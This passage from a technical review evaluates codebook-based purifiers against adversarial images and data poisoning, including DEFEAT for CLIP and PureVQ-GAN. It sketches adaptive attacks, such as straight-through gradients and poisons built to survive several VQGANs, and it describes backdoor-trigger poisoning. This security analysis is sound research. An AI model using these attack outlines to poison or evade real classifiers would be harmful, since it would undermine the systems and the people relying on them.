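Of the 18.5 points gained under FGSM at $\alpha = 0.1$, nearly 12 came from training on reconstructions and another 5 from changing codewords at random. Choosing the changes adversarially added less than 2 points, but on DamageNet it accounted for 3.7 of the 8.5 points gained. Much of the benefit therefore comes from training the classifier on slightly altered images.

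The search did work, however, which matters for every purifier with a codebook. At $\alpha = 0.1$, one gradient step changed 3.8% of the codes, or about 30 of the 784 that this VQGAN uses for a 224-by-224-pixel image. Larger steps changed more codes. Training on these changes helped more than training on the same number of random ones, so they were not arbitrary. In one of the group's examples, an otter looks more like a dog after reconstruction, so the step changed the picture's content as well as its texture.

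The perturbation had no fixed budget, but limiting each pixel's change to 4/255 left the trained classifier's performance almost unchanged. An attacker can evidently steer a discrete image code with one small step, using a gradient that treats the encoder, quantiser and decoder as an identity function. The group reports no accuracy on the resulting images, so it is unclear how far that step lowers accuracy. A test-time attacker could also repeat the step hundreds of times and replace the identity approximation with a better gradient.

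The group also tested the VQGAN when it was kept in place as a purifier. For ResNet50, accuracy under FGSM rose from 30.66% to 55.40%, while clean accuracy fell to 74.80%. The paper doesn't explain whether FGSM took the VQGAN into account, so the gain may partly reflect a weak attack. On DamageNet, whose images predate the purifier, accuracy rose only from 14.42% to 20.44%, which is a poor result against images that weren't designed to defeat it. The bottleneck may have been too wide, because 784 codes from a codebook of 16,384 carry up to 10,976 bits, enough to preserve much fine detail and perhaps much of the perturbation.

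### Training the encoder instead

Discrete adversarial training keeps the encoder fixed and trains the classifier to handle flipped codes. Bhagwatkar's group instead retrained a tokenizer's encoder to reduce harmful flips. For the UniTok classifier whose accuracy had fallen to zero under attack, this raised ImageNet accuracy at a perturbation budget of 2/255 to 40.3%, but lowered clean accuracy from 67.3% to 58.3%.

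The group also adversarially trained TiTok's encoder and codebook together with the classifier. This gave 79.4% accuracy at 2/255 on the ten-class photographs, compared with 64.4% when only the encoder changed. But making a codebook robust for one system can make it much less useful for others that share it. When the group used the jointly trained tokenizer in an image-search model, the model's accuracy on one search task fell from 71.8% to 15.2% even without an attack. With the encoder-only version, accuracy was 60.4% without an attack and 42.2% under attack.

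### A codebook inside a vision-language model

*Discrete Latent Features Ablate Adversarial Attack* (Yang Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEFEAT, which puts a codebook between an encoder and the final comparison with text. It is designed for models such as CLIP, which turn images and captions into vectors and label an image by finding the closest caption. Prompt tuning adapts such a model by freezing it and learning only a few vectors, which replace caption words such as "a photo of a".

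A summary of *Discrete Latent Features Ablate Adversarial Attack* on the website Paper Notes describes how the parts fit together. CLIP's image encoder outputs one vector for the whole image and one for each patch. DEFEAT passes the patch vectors through a vector-quantised autoencoder and combines the results into a second vector for the whole image. Each of the two image vectors then gives its own class probabilities, and the system averages them:

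$$p(y \mid x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_{\text{vq}}(y \mid x) + p_s(y \mid x)\big).$$

The unquantised half, $p_s$, is meant to protect clean accuracy. Quantising the whole-image vector directly would have been simpler, but a single code flip could then change the label. The prompts and the autoencoder are trained on adversarial images, while the encoder keeps frozen weights from TeCoA, an earlier adversarially trained version of CLIP.

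The results below are averages over 11 datasets, with 16 training images per class and a perturbation budget of 4/255. APT and FAP are earlier adversarial prompt tuning methods.

| Method | No attack | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | 33.67% | 10.79% |
| APT | 51.08% | 20.26% |
| FAP | 50.50% | 19.82% |
| DEFEAT | 50.98% | 36.05% |

DEFEAT explains the 16-point gain by saying that a clean patch and its attacked version often round to the same codeword. The evidence is a set of plots in which clean and attacked features lie closer together after quantisation. The summary does not report how many patches kept their codeword, and as with VQUNet, a smaller average change could still include a few large jumps.

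The explanation is plausible because an adversarially trained encoder's output should shift less under attack, and rounding cancels small shifts. But in a preliminary test, quantising the patch features raised accuracy under attack only from 11.21% to 12.90%, and lowered clean accuracy from 19.44% to 17.90%. Most of the final gain must therefore come from something else, possibly training the autoencoder on adversarial images or the use of a weak attack.

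A 100-step attack with a random start is longer than most in this field, but the summary doesn't establish whether its gradients passed through the quantiser. According to the summary, the paper tested no attack designed for quantisation. The summary also lists the attack's loss of a continuous gradient direction as an advantage of DEFEAT, but that would be gradient masking, not robustness. If PGD received gradients only from the unquantised half, it would not have been optimised against the quantised half, much as a classifier-only attack is not optimised against a purifier. For example, the unquantised half might give the right label a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one 0.6 under attack, while the quantised half still gave them 0.7 and 0.1. The averages would be 0.45 and 0.35, so the system would still choose the right label.

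An attacker could also backpropagate through DEFEAT's autoencoder using the straight-through gradient that trains it. Until someone reports a test of this attack, the 36.05% is best read as an upper bound that may be far above the true figure.

### Cleaning poisoned training images

In data poisoning, the attacker alters some of the images that a classifier learns from. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) used a VQGAN to clean such images before training. Its tests on CIFAR-10 covered three attacks that leave the labels correct and change pixels only slightly, typically by at most 8/255 or 16/255. Gradient Matching and Bullseye Polytope are designed to make the trained classifier mislabel one particular image. Narcissus instead trains it to respond to a faint pattern, called a trigger, which the attacker later adds to test images.

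The purifier reduces each image to an 8-by-8 grid of codes from a codebook of 512, which takes $64 \times 9 = 576$ bits. The group trained it on the poisoned dataset itself, with 1% of the images poisoned. Each cell below gives the share of poisoning attempts that succeeded and then the classifier's clean accuracy. The two PureGen purifiers refine each image over many steps. One uses a diffusion model and the other uses an energy-based model, which scores how natural an image looks.

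| Purifier | Gradient Matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.00%, 94.84% | 43.95%, 94.89% | 46.00%, 89.84% |
| JPEG | 0.00%, 90.00% | 1.78%, 92.94% | 0.00%, 90.40% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0.00%, 90.93% | 1.64%, 90.99% | 0.00%, 91.53% |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1.00%, 92.98% | 1.39%, 92.92% | 0.00%, 87.52% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0.00%, 92.80% | 1.64%, 94.61% | 0.00%, 91.43% |

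PureVQ-GAN stopped nearly every attempt, but so did JPEG, which has no learned codebook. These poisons are evidently fragile, so the table is not evidence that a codebook is especially good at removing them. PureVQ-GAN's advantage over JPEG is in clean accuracy, which was 1 to 3 points higher. Compared with the diffusion purifier, its clean accuracy was about 2 points higher under Gradient Matching, nearly 4 points higher under Narcissus, and level under Bullseye Polytope.

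Branch and colleagues attribute the defence to quantisation for two reasons. Even a codebook of 64 entries reduced poison success to almost zero, and a version without the discriminator also defended well, though its blurry output lowered accuracy. They argue that a continuous autoencoder could let the poison through, but they didn't test one.

The PureVQ-GAN paper also says that its method is more than 50 times faster than the iterative purifiers, but it reports no timings. A large speedup is likely because the method needs one pass instead of hundreds. However, the main model has 300 million parameters, so a single pass may take longer than one step of a smaller diffusion model.

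Their reported peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image quality, is harder to accept. It is above 40 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 1% of the pixel range. A 576-bit code is normally far too short for that. A network this large might manage it by partly memorising its training images, but then it should have reproduced the poisons as well. A purifier that changes its input by only 1% also could not remove a perturbation of 8/255, which is about 3%. The figure may compare something other than each poisoned image and its purified version.

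### Why a poisoner is easier to stop

A test-time attacker with access to the finished purifier $g$ and classifier $f$ can check every attempt and keep improving it. A poisoner has to choose perturbations $\delta_i$ for the training images first. The defender then trains the classifier on the purified results,

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(f_\theta(g(x_i + \delta_i)), y_i\big),$$

and the poison succeeds only if the classifier with weights $\theta^*$ makes the intended mistake. The perturbations must survive a purifier that may not exist yet and then still have the right effect on training. If they fail, the poisoner can't correct them. With Narcissus, the trigger has to get through the purifier a second time if the defender also purifies test images, as Branch's group recommends.

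This advantage depends on the poisoner not planning for the purifier. All three attacks are older than PureVQ-GAN, and the group did not test a poisoner who knew about it. Such a poisoner could train several VQGANs on similar images and look for poisons that survive all of them, much as Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet's secret autoencoders at test time. CIFAR-10 is public, so the poisoner could train these VQGANs on the same clean images as the defender.

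Branch's group describes the codebook as a bottleneck "that attackers cannot bypass", arguing that a poison can't precisely control which codewords the quantiser selects. Discrete adversarial training is evidence against this, since a single gradient step through a VQGAN produced harmful code changes, although that step used the same VQGAN that processed the result. A test with an informed poisoner would have to establish whether code changes chosen by an attacker carry over to a VQGAN trained later on data that includes the poison.
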